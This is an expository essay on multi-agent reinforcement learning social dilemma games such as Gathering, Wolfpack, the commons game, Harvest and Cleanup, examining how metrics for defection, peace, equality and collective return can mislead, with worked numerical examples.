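In Wolfpack, the 2017 paper's other game, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, and each gets more if both are within that distance. Leibo and colleagues explain the bonus with a story in which scavengers can steal a carcass more easily from a lone wolf than from a pair. The wolves don't need the beam to catch prey or earn rewards.

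The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so a pair that makes seven captures out of ten together scores 0.3. The score is 0 when every capture is joint and 1 when every capture is made alone. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus or the capture radius was larger. Some met up first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

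Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff matrices as they had for Gathering. They took cooperators from settings where the bonus and radius were large, and defectors from settings where both were small. They found all three classic dilemmas: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

In Wolfpack, a wolf that hunts alone may leave both wolves with less than they could have had, but it gives up nothing to hurt its partner. The game can therefore have avoidable welfare loss without costly harm. Neither the peace metric nor the beam-use rate would show that loss, because a wolf can hunt alone without firing at anyone.

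The lone-capture measure has two weaknesses. With a larger radius, a passing wolf is more likely to count as a partner, so part of the apparent rise in cooperation could occur without any change in behaviour. The measure also ignores the number of captures. If each wolf gets 2 for a joint capture and a lone wolf gets 1, two wolves that make five lone captures each in an episode earn 5 each. Hunting together earns them more if they manage at least three joint captures in that time, but with only two they earn 4 each, less than they would by hunting alone.

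### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor. Agents with a higher factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging brings a benefit only later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 0.07. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack.

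Leibo and colleagues found that agents defected less when they learned from a store of 1,000,000 steps of recent experience rather than 100,000. They suggest that extra experience in Gathering improves dodging more than aiming, which makes attacking less worthwhile. If so, more shots should miss. Counting hits would help to test this, but the beam-use rate can't show it because it counts hits and misses together.

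Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can mostly ignore its rival while picking apples peacefully, but it has to track and aim to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler because hunting together requires coordination. On this account, larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

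The Gathering result got more attention. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues wrote in a 2017 DeepMind blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that agents capable of more complex strategies tried to tag more often however scarce the apples were. An article in Business Standard called these agents "more intelligent" and described the result as chilling. But the comparison is between small and large networks from 2017, so it is poor evidence about how aggressive today's far larger systems would be.

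### Attack, retaliation and protection

In Gathering, firing the beam is the obvious way to defect, and how often an agent fires is a fairly good sign of defection. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how cooperative an opponent was by watching it play, and they name firing frequency as the main clue. The network's estimates rose almost linearly with the opponent's true degree of cooperation. The researchers then built an agent that responds with slightly more cooperation than it detects. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started as defectors.

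The beam-use rate doesn't show which agent started a fight. If one agent always fires first and the other only fires back, both can have the same rate. Playing each policy against a rival that never fires would distinguish them, because the agent that only fires back would never shoot. The mixed pairings in Leibo and colleagues' procedure could serve as this test if researchers recorded shots as well as rewards.

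In larger groups, an agent may also fire to protect others. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained agents in Harvest, where an agent loses 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. In one set of experiments, each agent's reward included the rewards of its neighbours in a social network. The agents with the most neighbours usually fired among the most shots and collected the least. In one five-agent network, the two best-connected agents had summed shot counts of about 20, and the other three had about 5, 6 and 18.

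Gao and Ventresca conclude that these agents were punishing over-harvesters to protect their neighbours' apples, and classify their shooting as cooperative. They infer this largely from the agents' rewards and low harvests. When the network was a star, with one agent connected to all the others, the central agent learned to punish over-harvesters in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired indiscriminately at one another, and the group's return was lower than in any other network. A high shot count could therefore come from agents protecting the apples or from agents fighting over them.

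Self-defence causes a similar problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced a collection of test games, includes a game about territory in which an aggressive outsider joins a group of eight. According to the paper, a group that divides the land fairly and can still defend itself should do much better than one that divides it just as fairly but has forgotten how to fight. If researchers measured defection by the beam-use rate, the more successful group could appear to defect more.

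### Later games and the same names

Researchers still count shots. In 2026, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* reported the total number of zaps in versions of Harvest and Cleanup where a zap sends its target to a random starting point. The target loses its position but, unlike a player tagged in Gathering, is not out of play for a fixed period, so the harm is of a different kind.

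Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original scarcity and removal-time experiment with agents from 2025 or 2026. Gallego used Gathering in 2026, but his ten agents ran code written by a language model, and he fixed both the respawn and removal times at 25 steps. His results therefore can't show whether newer agents would respond to scarcity and removal time as the 2017 networks did.

Game names can also mislead. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses "Gathering" for Perolat and colleagues' commons game. In that game, greedy picking can reduce the future supply of apples even if no one fires a shot. This can't happen in the 2017 Gathering, where apples grow back after a fixed time.

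The meaning of "Wolfpack" has also changed. *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) uses the name for a team game with three predators and two prey, in which at least two predators must surround a prey to catch it. That rule makes lone captures impossible, so there would be none for the 2017 measure of defection to count.

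## The commons game: when tagging raises collective return

In Gathering, two aggressive agents harvested less than two peaceful ones in every setting that qualified as a social dilemma. Perolat and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their commons game, for which they designed the four metrics. Late in training, their agents tagged each other more and more, and the group's harvest went up. In this game, then, a fall in peace did not mean a loss of welfare.

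### Apples, neighbours and the beam

Twelve agents share a large open map in episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that eats an apple gets a reward of 1 and leaves the cell empty. At each later step, a new apple may grow there, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
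| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Apples regrow ten times more slowly with two apples nearby than with five. One agent can walk through a patch, take a few apples and come back later to find most of them regrown. Several agents in the same patch can remove every apple, even if none of them picks unusually fast. When Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, it learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing. They designed the large map so that one agent could not strip it but a group easily could.

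The game resembles laboratory experiments in which people move a figure around a screen to collect resources. In some, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a time-out beam, five squares wide, that removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. They consider this more realistic because it affects the game itself and not just the scores. The tagger gives up the apples it could have picked while chasing and aiming, so an aimed tag is costly harm under the second definition.

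### Three phases of training

The agents learned independently, using small deep Q-networks like those in Gathering. Perolat and colleagues divide training into three phases, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naive phase lasts until about episode 900. The agents wander around and eat whatever apples they bump into, apples stay plentiful, and U is close to its peak. P rises steadily because, according to Perolat and colleagues, the agents find no benefit in tagging and learn not to do it. Part of the rise may also come from the agents acting at random less often as training goes on, as in Gathering, which reduces accidental tags.

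In the tragedy phase, the agents have become too good at finding apples. They all harvest as fast as possible, and at the worst point no apples are left about halfway through the episode. S, which was already slipping, drops sharply. U falls to less than half its value at the start of training, when the agents acted at random.

The recovery begins around episode 1,500. Agents discover that when apples are scarce, they can tag a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They then learn to do the same when apples are less scarce. P declines steadily while U and S rise to slightly above their pre-collapse levels. Exploration can't explain this fall in P, because the agents are not acting more randomly than before.

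Even after this recovery, the group collected only slightly more than it had thousands of episodes earlier, when its agents had learned very little.

### Why fewer harvesters can collect more

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to there being fewer active agents. Each tag removes one harvester from the map for 25 steps, which gives the apples time to regrow. When enough agents are removed, the rest can harvest as greedily as they like without depleting the apples.

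A simplified orchard shows how large this effect could be. It starts with 200 apples and regrows at most one per step. Each of the twelve agents can pick 0.15 apples per step, or 150 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If all twelve pick at full speed, they take 1.8 apples per step, the stock shrinks by at least 0.8 per step, and the orchard is bare within 250 steps. With six agents in time-out on average, the other six take 0.9 per step and the stock holds. In the third row of the table, all twelve agents are in play but pick no faster than the orchard regrows. The totals exclude any apples the agents could gain by stripping the trees at the end of the episode.

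| Behaviour | P | Apples in total | Apples per agent | Costly harm | Avoidable welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy picking, no tags | 12 | at most 450 | at most 37.5 | no | yes |
| Greedy picking, half the agents in time-out | 6 | 900 | 75 | yes | yes |
| Restrained picking, no tags | 12 | 1,000 | 83 | no | no |

Keeping six agents out takes 240 tags per episode, or 20 per agent. Each tag harms its victim, yet every agent ends up with at least twice what it would have had under greedy peace. Tagging thus removes much of the avoidable loss in the first row. A smaller loss remains relative to the third row, because all twelve agents would be better off if they didn't use the beam and picked more slowly. P is 12 in both the worst and best rows.

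In the real experiment, the comparison between the tragedy and maturity phases matches the first two rows. But the agents also changed in other ways between those phases, so the timing alone doesn't establish that tagging caused the recovery. Perolat and colleagues therefore repeated the training without the tagging action. Agents that couldn't tag ended with a much lower S than those that could, and often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. S measures only timing, but a bare patch in this game produces no more apples, so early depletion also loses apples that could have grown.

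The control is good evidence that the beam helped, but it doesn't show why. The beam takes harvesters out of play, and it can also lead them to avoid places where other agents are likely to shoot. Removing random agents at the same rate as in the original experiment, but without a beam, would separate the two effects. If the stock still recovered, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

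In a later experiment that comes close to this test, Willis and colleagues trained between one and seven agents in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game descended from the commons game. Groups of two to four sustained a good harvest in all five runs. With five to seven agents the harvest collapsed, because each agent kept the whole benefit of an extra apple while more agents shared the loss from reduced regrowth. A single agent collected more than any of the groups.

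In another experiment, the agents shared their rewards. When each of the seven kept 46% of its own reward and split the rest among the others, the group collected 208 apples on average. When each kept 29%, the group collected 540, which was still less than one agent could collect alone. Once the agents shared their rewards almost equally, all seven would have gained if six had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples. Tagging is a crude way to get the same effect, by sending agents into time-out.

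### Tagging as the dominant choice

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to test whether the group does best when everybody tags. To make the diagrams, they mixed trained taggers and non-taggers in different proportions and let them play together.

After 500 episodes of training, each additional agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others, both taggers and non-taggers. So even in the naivety phase, when P was rising, the agents were giving up tagging, which they had little reason to keep doing because its benefits went to the rest of the group.

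By episode 3,000, tagging was the dominant choice, since a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the other players did. The only Nash equilibrium had all twelve agents tagging. However, the average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. The group would therefore have collected more with some tagging than with none, but selfish agents would tag more than was good for the group.

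Perolat and colleagues call this equilibrium socially deficient. The term refers to the average return, which can rise without every agent gaining. Suppose each agent earns 50 when all twelve tag, while in the mixed group the five taggers earn 90 and the seven non-taggers earn 40. The average rises to about 61, but the seven non-taggers are worse off. If these are the only feasible outcomes, the one where everyone tags is Pareto-efficient despite its lower total.

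If the agents can take turns, all-out tagging is an avoidable welfare loss over a long series of episodes, even if it isn't one in any single episode. An agent that tags in five episodes out of twelve and doesn't tag in the other seven averages about 61, compared with 50 for each agent when all of them tag. The agents would still need some way to enforce the turns, since each would earn more by tagging every time.

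The late diagram also shows that, with more than five non-taggers in the group, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers but hurt the non-taggers. Taggers gain because they have fewer armed rivals. A non-tagger does better with a few taggers around than with none, even though they may fire at it, probably because they also remove the other eleven agents who are eating its apples. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's 2011 definition of conflict excluded adversarial effort that benefits third parties, so some of this tagging might not count as conflict.

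The diagrams include only two kinds of player. The non-taggers are agents without a working beam, and they have no particular tendency to leave apples on the trees. Seven non-taggers is therefore the best mix of these two policies, but the game allows better outcomes.

Willis and colleagues diagrammed the choice that is missing here, between harvesting with restraint and defecting. Their defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, while their cooperators were more restrained. Each additional cooperator raised the group's total, up to a group of seven cooperators, so the total had no interior peak, even though an agent always earned more by defecting.

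Perolat and colleagues didn't train a group on its total reward in the 2017 experiment, so we don't know how much less the mature taggers collected than restrained harvesters would have. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* offers some evidence that the loss was avoidable. Its method learns a reward model from comparisons of whole episodes and trains the agents on the predicted rewards. When the comparisons were based on efficiency, one version of the model learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no other apples around it. When they were based on both efficiency and peace, P increased and U didn't fall. With suitable rewards, a group can therefore keep its orchard alive without relying on time-outs.

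### Territory and inequality

An owner who alone can harvest a patch has good reason to look after it. To test whether an agent would learn to create such a private patch by force, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag. This agent learned to hold a territory, moving around a smaller part of the map than the others and collecting more apples. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map, while the stock inside the territory stayed healthy.

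Similarly, lobster fishers have divided fishing grounds into territories, and participants in a laboratory game much like this one often divided the resource the same way.

In a second experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the map made exclusion easier or harder. Perolat and colleagues compared four maps with the same basic layout:

- One map has four walled regions with a single entrance each.
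- Another has the same walls, but the apples in one region are closer together and regrow faster.
- A third has two additional entrances to each region.
- The last has no interior walls.

Equality was lower on maps where an agent could guard a region more easily. To find out whether the same agent stayed ahead, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its reward from then on. It had no lasting advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls. With single entrances and equal regions, its lead lasted a long time, but the others eventually caught up. On the map with one richer region, the others never caught up.

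E for a single episode is the same whether one agent always wins or the winner changes from episode to episode.

A low E may also indicate harm or loss, depending on how the inequality arose and what the owners leave unpicked. Suppose four agents in the simplified orchard above each hold a region and pick at full speed, while the other eight get nothing. The owners collect 150 apples each, or 600 in total, so E is 4/12, or 0.33.

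The orchard could have grown 1,000 apples, so there is room for 400 more. If the owners let the other eight in to pick this surplus, each of the eight would get 50 apples and the owners would lose nothing, so keeping them out is an avoidable welfare loss. But if the regions grew only 600 apples, every extra apple for an outsider would come out of an owner's harvest, and the same returns and E of 0.33 would be efficient.

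We also can't tell from E how the owners keep their regions. They may tag every intruder, which is costly harm. Or the others may have learned to stay away, in which case nobody fires and P is 12. An agent might also collect more because it forages better or happened to settle in a richer region. The experiment with the lone tagger fits the first two explanations, and its low equality reflects ownership by force. Yet the slope of the late Schelling diagram suggests that the excluded agents may have been no worse off than with no tagger, since they would have stripped the tagger's territory along with everything else.

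The return of the worst-off agents is a more direct answer to this question than E. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the lowest return in the group alongside the total and the Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and so falls sharply if any agent is left with very little. The experiments used a version of Commons Harvest in which the beam carries a penalty. Agents that took one another's actual rewards into account produced the highest collective return, which would have looked like a success if the paper had reported only U. But nearly all of the extra harvest went to a single agent, and Nash welfare did not improve.

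### Over-harvesting as harm

Agents can harm each other without the beam. Eating an apple slows regrowth for everybody, and eating the last one in a patch stops it. An agent that does this may hurt the others more than one that fires the beam, but neither P nor the beam-use rate measures that harm.

Suppose eating a particular apple prevents 9 apples from growing back later, which the twelve agents would have shared equally. The picker gains 1 apple now and loses 0.75 later, for a net gain of 0.25. The other eleven lose 0.75 each, for a total of 8.25. In the simplified orchard, an agent tagged for 25 steps loses 3.75 apples. Picking the apple therefore does more than twice as much damage to others as tagging an agent, but it doesn't change any metric of hostility.

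According to Perolat and colleagues, agents keep harvesting as long as their own share of the future loss is smaller than the gain from the apple they take. This behaviour leads to the tragedy phase. The peace measure, P, had been rising for hundreds of episodes by the time the stock collapsed, so the agents were doing some of their worst damage to each other during a fairly peaceful period.

The objection is right that depletion harms others, but it is less convincing as a reason to put depletion and tagging in one category. The picker takes the apple for its own reward and gives up nothing in order to hurt its rivals, so this isn't costly harm, however much the others lose. If lowering someone else's future harvest were enough to make an act hostile, eating almost any apple in this game would be an attack. To avoid that, one would need a threshold to separate normal from excessive harvesting.

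Some later work sets such a threshold. *Cooperate or Collapse (2024)* introduced GovSim, a resource-sharing game for language models that has no tagging beam. The paper follows Perolat and colleagues in using several metrics. Its over-usage metric is the percentage of harvesting actions that exceed the sustainable amount. Its efficiency metric compares the harvest with the maximum possible, which the original U does not.

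*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons (2026)* adapts the over-usage measure to groups in which one agent has more power than the rest. An agent over-uses the resource when it takes more than an equal share of that round's sustainable harvest. The paper reports over-usage separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates to show who is responsible for depletion. The measure can flag harmless behaviour. If four agents can sustainably take 60 units in total, and one takes 20 while the others take 10 each, the first agent has exceeded its share of 15, but the total of 50 is still sustainable.

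Neither threshold is easy to apply to the commons game, where the effect of eating an apple depends on the apples around it. Taking one from a dense patch may do almost no harm, while taking the last one can be disastrous. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure for its versions of the game, the number of apples left on the map. This tracks the stock directly but doesn't show who depleted it.

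### Attempts to repeat the recovery

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reproduces the 2017 pattern with deep Q-networks, including the collapse and the later recovery, but in only one run. With PPO, a learning algorithm that has become more common in this field, agents rewarded for their own apples fell into the tragedy phase and stayed there, even after long training and with various settings.

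The paper suggests that the difference lies in what the agents learn from. A deep Q-network stores past experience, so it can keep learning from episodes in which apples were plentiful. PPO learns only from recent play, and once the agents have become greedy, that play takes place in stripped orchards. If this is right, the third phase is partly due to the learning algorithm, and the rules of the game don't make it inevitable. Adding a store of past experience to PPO in the same game would be a good test.

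*In Trust We Survive (2026)* compares agents that learn how far to trust one another with agents that don't, in a grid game where a harvested tile yields little or nothing for a while. Over 30 runs, the trusting agents had fewer conflicts per step and kept the resource in better condition. In that paper, "conflict" means a clash over a resource, not a tag. Fewer tags mean fewer time-outs and so more harvesters on the map, but fewer clashes don't have that effect, so the result doesn't contradict the 2017 mechanism.

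In the most recent test, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five language models in OpenHarvest, a version of the game that hides each kind of apple's value and regrowth rate. An agent can zap another without losing points. The zap sends the victim back to a starting position and freezes it for 12 steps. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the agents could carry notes from one trial to the next.

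All eight models tested ran out of apples before the end of every trial. A team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept the orchard going much longer than the rest by waiting for apples to regrow. It had the highest return and one of the most even distributions. But its orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, nearly all of its agents had noted that saving apples was pointless because others would eat them.

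So a free beam and a shortage of apples are not enough to produce the 2017 recovery. The main results include no count of zaps, so they don't show whether the language models ignored the beam or used it badly. The models also had much less practice. They had five trials and no further training of their networks, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents went through about 1,500 episodes before their harvest began to recover.

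Guo, Fang and colleagues also put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent in a team with four other models. It soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the weaker teams. The lone tagger of 2017 protected part of the map from eleven greedy neighbours, but none of them could tag it back.

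## Harvest and Cleanup: fines and free-riding

In the commons game, tagging raised the harvest by keeping some agents away from the apples, and it took no points from anyone. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier version of their paper on Schelling diagrams, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replaced the time-out with a fine in two games for five agents. Harvest is a commons dilemma like the earlier game, in which each agent gains by taking too many apples. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which some agent has to do unrewarded work before any apples grow.

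### The price of a hit

An apple is worth 1 point in both games. When the fining beam hits an agent, that agent loses 50 points and the agent that fired loses 1. An agent that misses loses no points. No agent receives the lost points, so each hit lowers the sum of returns by 51 points and lowers U by 0.051 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Fifteen hits from the fining beam reduce the group's total reward by 765, which is a lot in Harvest. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives 750 as the best collective reward that Hughes and colleagues' agents reached in the game.

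Under the regrowth rule, an empty cell grows a new apple at each step with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and 0 if none do. A cell that always has three apples nearby produces about one apple every 20 steps, or 50 in an episode. So one hit reduces the group's total reward by about as much as the best-placed cell can add in an entire episode.

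A fine has to protect more than one cell to produce a net gain for the group. Suppose an agent is about to strip a patch with ten empty cells, each with two apples nearby, at step 200. If the patch stays in that condition, those cells could produce about 160 apples over the remaining 800 steps. One fine that stops the agent would therefore gain the group about 109 points net.

### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

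A selfish agent has little reason to police the orchard, since it pays for the shot and shares the saved apples with everyone else. Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and these agents did badly in both games. The researchers then changed what the agents learn to maximise. They borrowed a model from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player with payoff $r_i$ has the utility

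$$u_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is the average amount by which the other players are ahead of player $i$, and $A_i$ is the average amount by which they are behind. Both averages run over all $N-1$ other players, counting zero for anyone who isn't ahead (in $B_i$) or behind (in $A_i$).

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

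The envy term can lead a player to fine others even when doing so lowers its own score. Suppose one of five players has 10 points and the other four have 20 each. If the poorest player has $\alpha = 5$ and no guilt term, its utility is 10 − 5 × (40/4) = −40. If it fines one of the others, it drops to 9 points and its target drops to −30. Only three players are then ahead of it, by 11 points each, so its utility rises to 9 − 5 × (33/4) = −32.25 even though it has lost a point.

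Agents in a grid game collect apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at each step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead gave each agent a running total of every player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less.

Another experiment tested the envy term by itself, in a small game with two agents in separate rooms. The left room started with twice as many apples. The agent on the right could press a button that destroyed any apples the left agent hadn't yet collected. Selfish agents didn't press it. Agents with the envy term did, even though they gained no apples by it, which caused an avoidable loss of welfare.

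### One agent with the envy term in Harvest

In Harvest, when just one of the five agents had the envy term, the group ate more apples, and the apples lasted longer into the episode. That agent fined the others when they over-harvested, and they learned to hold back. Giving all five agents the guilt term produced only a small improvement.

Timing seems to explain much of this. The harm from stripping a patch appears hundreds of steps later, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two. But the agent that strips the patch immediately takes the lead in points, which triggers the envy term and then a fine. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop.

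However, the term depends only on points, not on the condition of the orchard. An agent that earned more by finding dense patches and harvesting them carefully would trigger it just as much. The method works in Harvest to the extent that the agent who is ahead at a given moment is also the one damaging the orchard.

Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation grossly inefficient because the group lost so much to fines. They note that in human experiments, too, punishment can cancel much of the gain from cooperation.

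### Apples eaten and collective return

Only apples and fines affect reward in Harvest, so the sum of returns is the number of apples eaten minus 51 for each hit. Suppose five greedy agents eat 300 apples in an episode, and five restrained agents eat 700.

| Episode | Apples eaten | Hits | Sum of returns | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy picking, no fines | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.300 |
| Restrained picking, 4 hits | 700 | 4 | 496 | 0.496 |
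| Restrained picking, 10 hits | 700 | 10 | 190 | 0.190 |
| Restrained picking, no fines | 700 | 0 | 700 | 0.700 |

All three restrained groups eat the same number of apples, 400 more than the greedy group. The group with ten hits still has a lower collective return than the greedy group, because the fines outweigh the extra apples from the eighth hit onward, when they total 408.

Hughes and colleagues plot both measures for Harvest, which is more useful than either alone. Each hit adds 51 points to the difference between them, so readers can work out the number of hits. In the ten-hit episode, the difference is 510 points. If a paper reports only collective return, readers can't tell a well-kept orchard with many fines from a stripped orchard with none.

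The fining beam also weakens a common inference, argued for by Jaques and colleagues, that given how these games work, agents with a higher collective reward must have learned to cooperate better. With the beam, the reward can also rise because agents have stopped hitting each other. In Wei and colleagues' experiments in Cleanup, for example, returns were negative early in training but rose quickly as the agents learned not to punish, which agents can learn while remaining entirely selfish in other ways.

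### Why the two beams affect U differently

A time-out and a fine both hurt the target, but the loss enters the totals in different ways.

| | Time-out beam | Fining beam |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss to the target | 25 steps without picking | 50 points |
| Direct cost to the shooter | time spent chasing and aiming | the same, plus 1 point for a hit |
| Effect on the sum of returns | only through the number of apples eaten | a loss of 51 points, plus any change in apples eaten |
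| Effect on peace (P) | lowers it | none |

If rivals pick four apples that an agent would have picked during its time-out, the target gets four fewer apples but the sum of returns is unchanged, so U does not measure the harm to the target. If the target's absence also lets the orchard recover, U goes up. A fine always lowers U by its full amount, whether or not it protects anything.

A lower U in Harvest than in the commons game therefore partly reflects the designers' choice of a 50-point fine, and doesn't mean that the agents in Harvest fought more. If a hit took 5 points from its target and 1 from the shooter, and the agents behaved the same way, the ten-hit episode would have a sum of 640 instead of 190. If the designers had given the fine to the shooter or shared it among the group, most of the loss would have disappeared from the sum.

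Later papers have used both the time-out beam and the fining beam in games called Harvest. In 2026, Demir and colleagues used a version with a 25-step time-out, so its collective return is not comparable with that of a version with fines.

### The same fine under two definitions

A fine that saves a patch is costly harm, because the shooter gives up a point to make another agent lose 50. Whether there is also an avoidable welfare loss depends on what would have happened without the fines. The four-hit episode is 196 points better than greedy picking, so the fines may be a net gain if the orchard would otherwise have been bare. It is 204 points worse than the same restraint without fines.

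Even a net gain may not benefit everyone. Suppose each agent in the four-hit episode eats 140 apples, compared with 60 under greedy picking. If the shooter fines each of the other four once, they end up with 90 points each and the shooter with 136, for a total of 496, and all five are better off than under greedy picking. If all four hits land on the same agent, the total is still 496, but that agent ends up with −60 points, far fewer than under greedy picking.

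Demir and colleagues build part of this distinction into their labels. They count a shot as defection only if its target wasn't defecting, so shooting an over-harvester doesn't make the shooter a defector. This rule seems sensible for measuring cooperation, but it would be a poor way to measure harm, because a shot at an over-harvester has the same effect on its target as any other shot.

Under the original formula, equality (E) is 0.93 when the shooter spreads out its four hits and 0.67 when it concentrates them. But fines can push returns so far below zero that the formula becomes meaningless. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023), which tests several kinds of agents in Harvest and Cleanup, handles negative values by shifting the lowest one to just above zero before computing equality.

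Shifting returns this way makes E well behaved but removes some information. With all four hits on one agent, the shifted E is 0.80. If that agent takes 20 hits instead, it finishes at −860, but the shifted E is still 0.80 because the shift sets the worst-off agent's return to roughly zero in both cases, and the gaps between its return and the others' grow in proportion to the shifted total.

### Cleanup: a loss without a shot

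In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard and waste collects in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that level. Agents have a second beam that removes waste, but they earn nothing for using it, and they can't pick apples while they are at the river.

At each step, a new cell of waste appears with probability 0.5 until waste covers 40% of the river. To hold waste steady below that limit, the group has to clear about one cell every two steps throughout the episode, or about 500 cells per 1,000 steps. Each agent would earn more reward if the others did the clearing.

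If all five agents wait in the orchard, no apples grow and everyone's return is zero. This welfare loss is total and avoidable, but no agent has fired at another, so the beam-use rate is zero and peace is at its maximum of 5. Equality and sustainability are undefined, because there are no rewards to divide and no times at which anyone received one.

U is zero, which shows the loss but not its cause, because a group that eats 51 apples and scores one hit also has a U of zero. Hughes and colleagues therefore also measure contribution to the public good, as the total number of waste cells that the agents clean. They call this measure P, the letter that Perolat and colleagues used for peace in 2017, so a falling P means more tagging in the commons game but less cleaning in Cleanup.

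Free-riding lowers everyone's return, but a free-rider doesn't give up any reward to hurt the others. It stays in the orchard to collect apples.

### Two cleaners out of five

In Cleanup, the guilt term worked and the envy term didn't, the reverse of the result in Harvest. Groups of five agents with the guilt term reached a high collective return, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent with more reward than the others can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for them to eat.

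In Harvest, an agent can respond to a fine by stopping what it was doing. Fining a free-rider in Cleanup does not work the same way, because the agent would have to leave the orchard, find the river and start cleaning, and nothing about the fine indicates this. The guilt term worked only when a large share of the group had it, while in Harvest one agent with the envy term was enough.

The arrangement with two cleaners is efficient but unequal. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and agents who switch jobs lose time walking to and from the river.

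| Arrangement | Returns | Sum | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any cleaning | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Two clean, three pick | 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 280 | 0.74 |
| Everyone does some of both | 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 225 | 1 |

When agents move from hardly any cleaning to a division of labour, everyone gains, including the cleaners, whose returns double. Equality (E) still falls from 1 to 0.74. This fall does not indicate conflict, because the agents have just escaped a large avoidable loss.

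The cleaners would prefer that everyone do some of both, but the pickers would not, so neither arrangement is better for everybody. If the agents swapped roles between episodes, each would average 56 points, which is more than 45.

Eccles and colleagues point out that the policies with the highest collective return in Cleanup have some agents cleaning while others eat. It may therefore be impossible to achieve both maximum return and high equality in the same episode.

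Contributions stayed more equal among their own agents, one selfish agent and four imitators trained together. The imitators received an extra reward for matching how much the selfish agent helped others. The selfish agent learned to clean from time to time, several imitators joined it, and they all ate the apples that followed.

That equality was partly built in for one type of imitator, whose extra reward depended directly on matching the amount of cleaning. The other type had to learn which actions helped and did nearly as well, which is better evidence that the behaviour can develop without a cleaning count in the reward. Cleaning and collective reward soon fell when the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the trained selfish agent and let the copies keep learning.

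People who play Cleanup face the same trade-off. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who cleaned more than their group's average ate fewer apples than its other members (regression coefficient −0.97), but groups that cleaned more on average ate more apples (coefficient 3.69). Ranking players by their own returns would therefore put many of those who contributed most to their group near the bottom.

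### Measuring how agents share the work

Equality of rewards doesn't tell us who does the cleaning. Wei and colleagues measure that separately. They count the steps $L^i$ on which agent $i$ uses the cleaning action, and define

$$C = \frac{\sum_i L^i}{T}, \qquad M = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |L^i - L^j|}{2(N-1)\sum_i L^i}.$$

C is the number of cleaning actions per step for the whole group. M is the equality of labour, which ranges from 0, when one agent does all the cleaning, to 1, when every agent does the same amount. C counts attempts, so an agent that fires its cleaning beam at clear water raises C without removing any waste. Hughes and colleagues count the waste removed instead.

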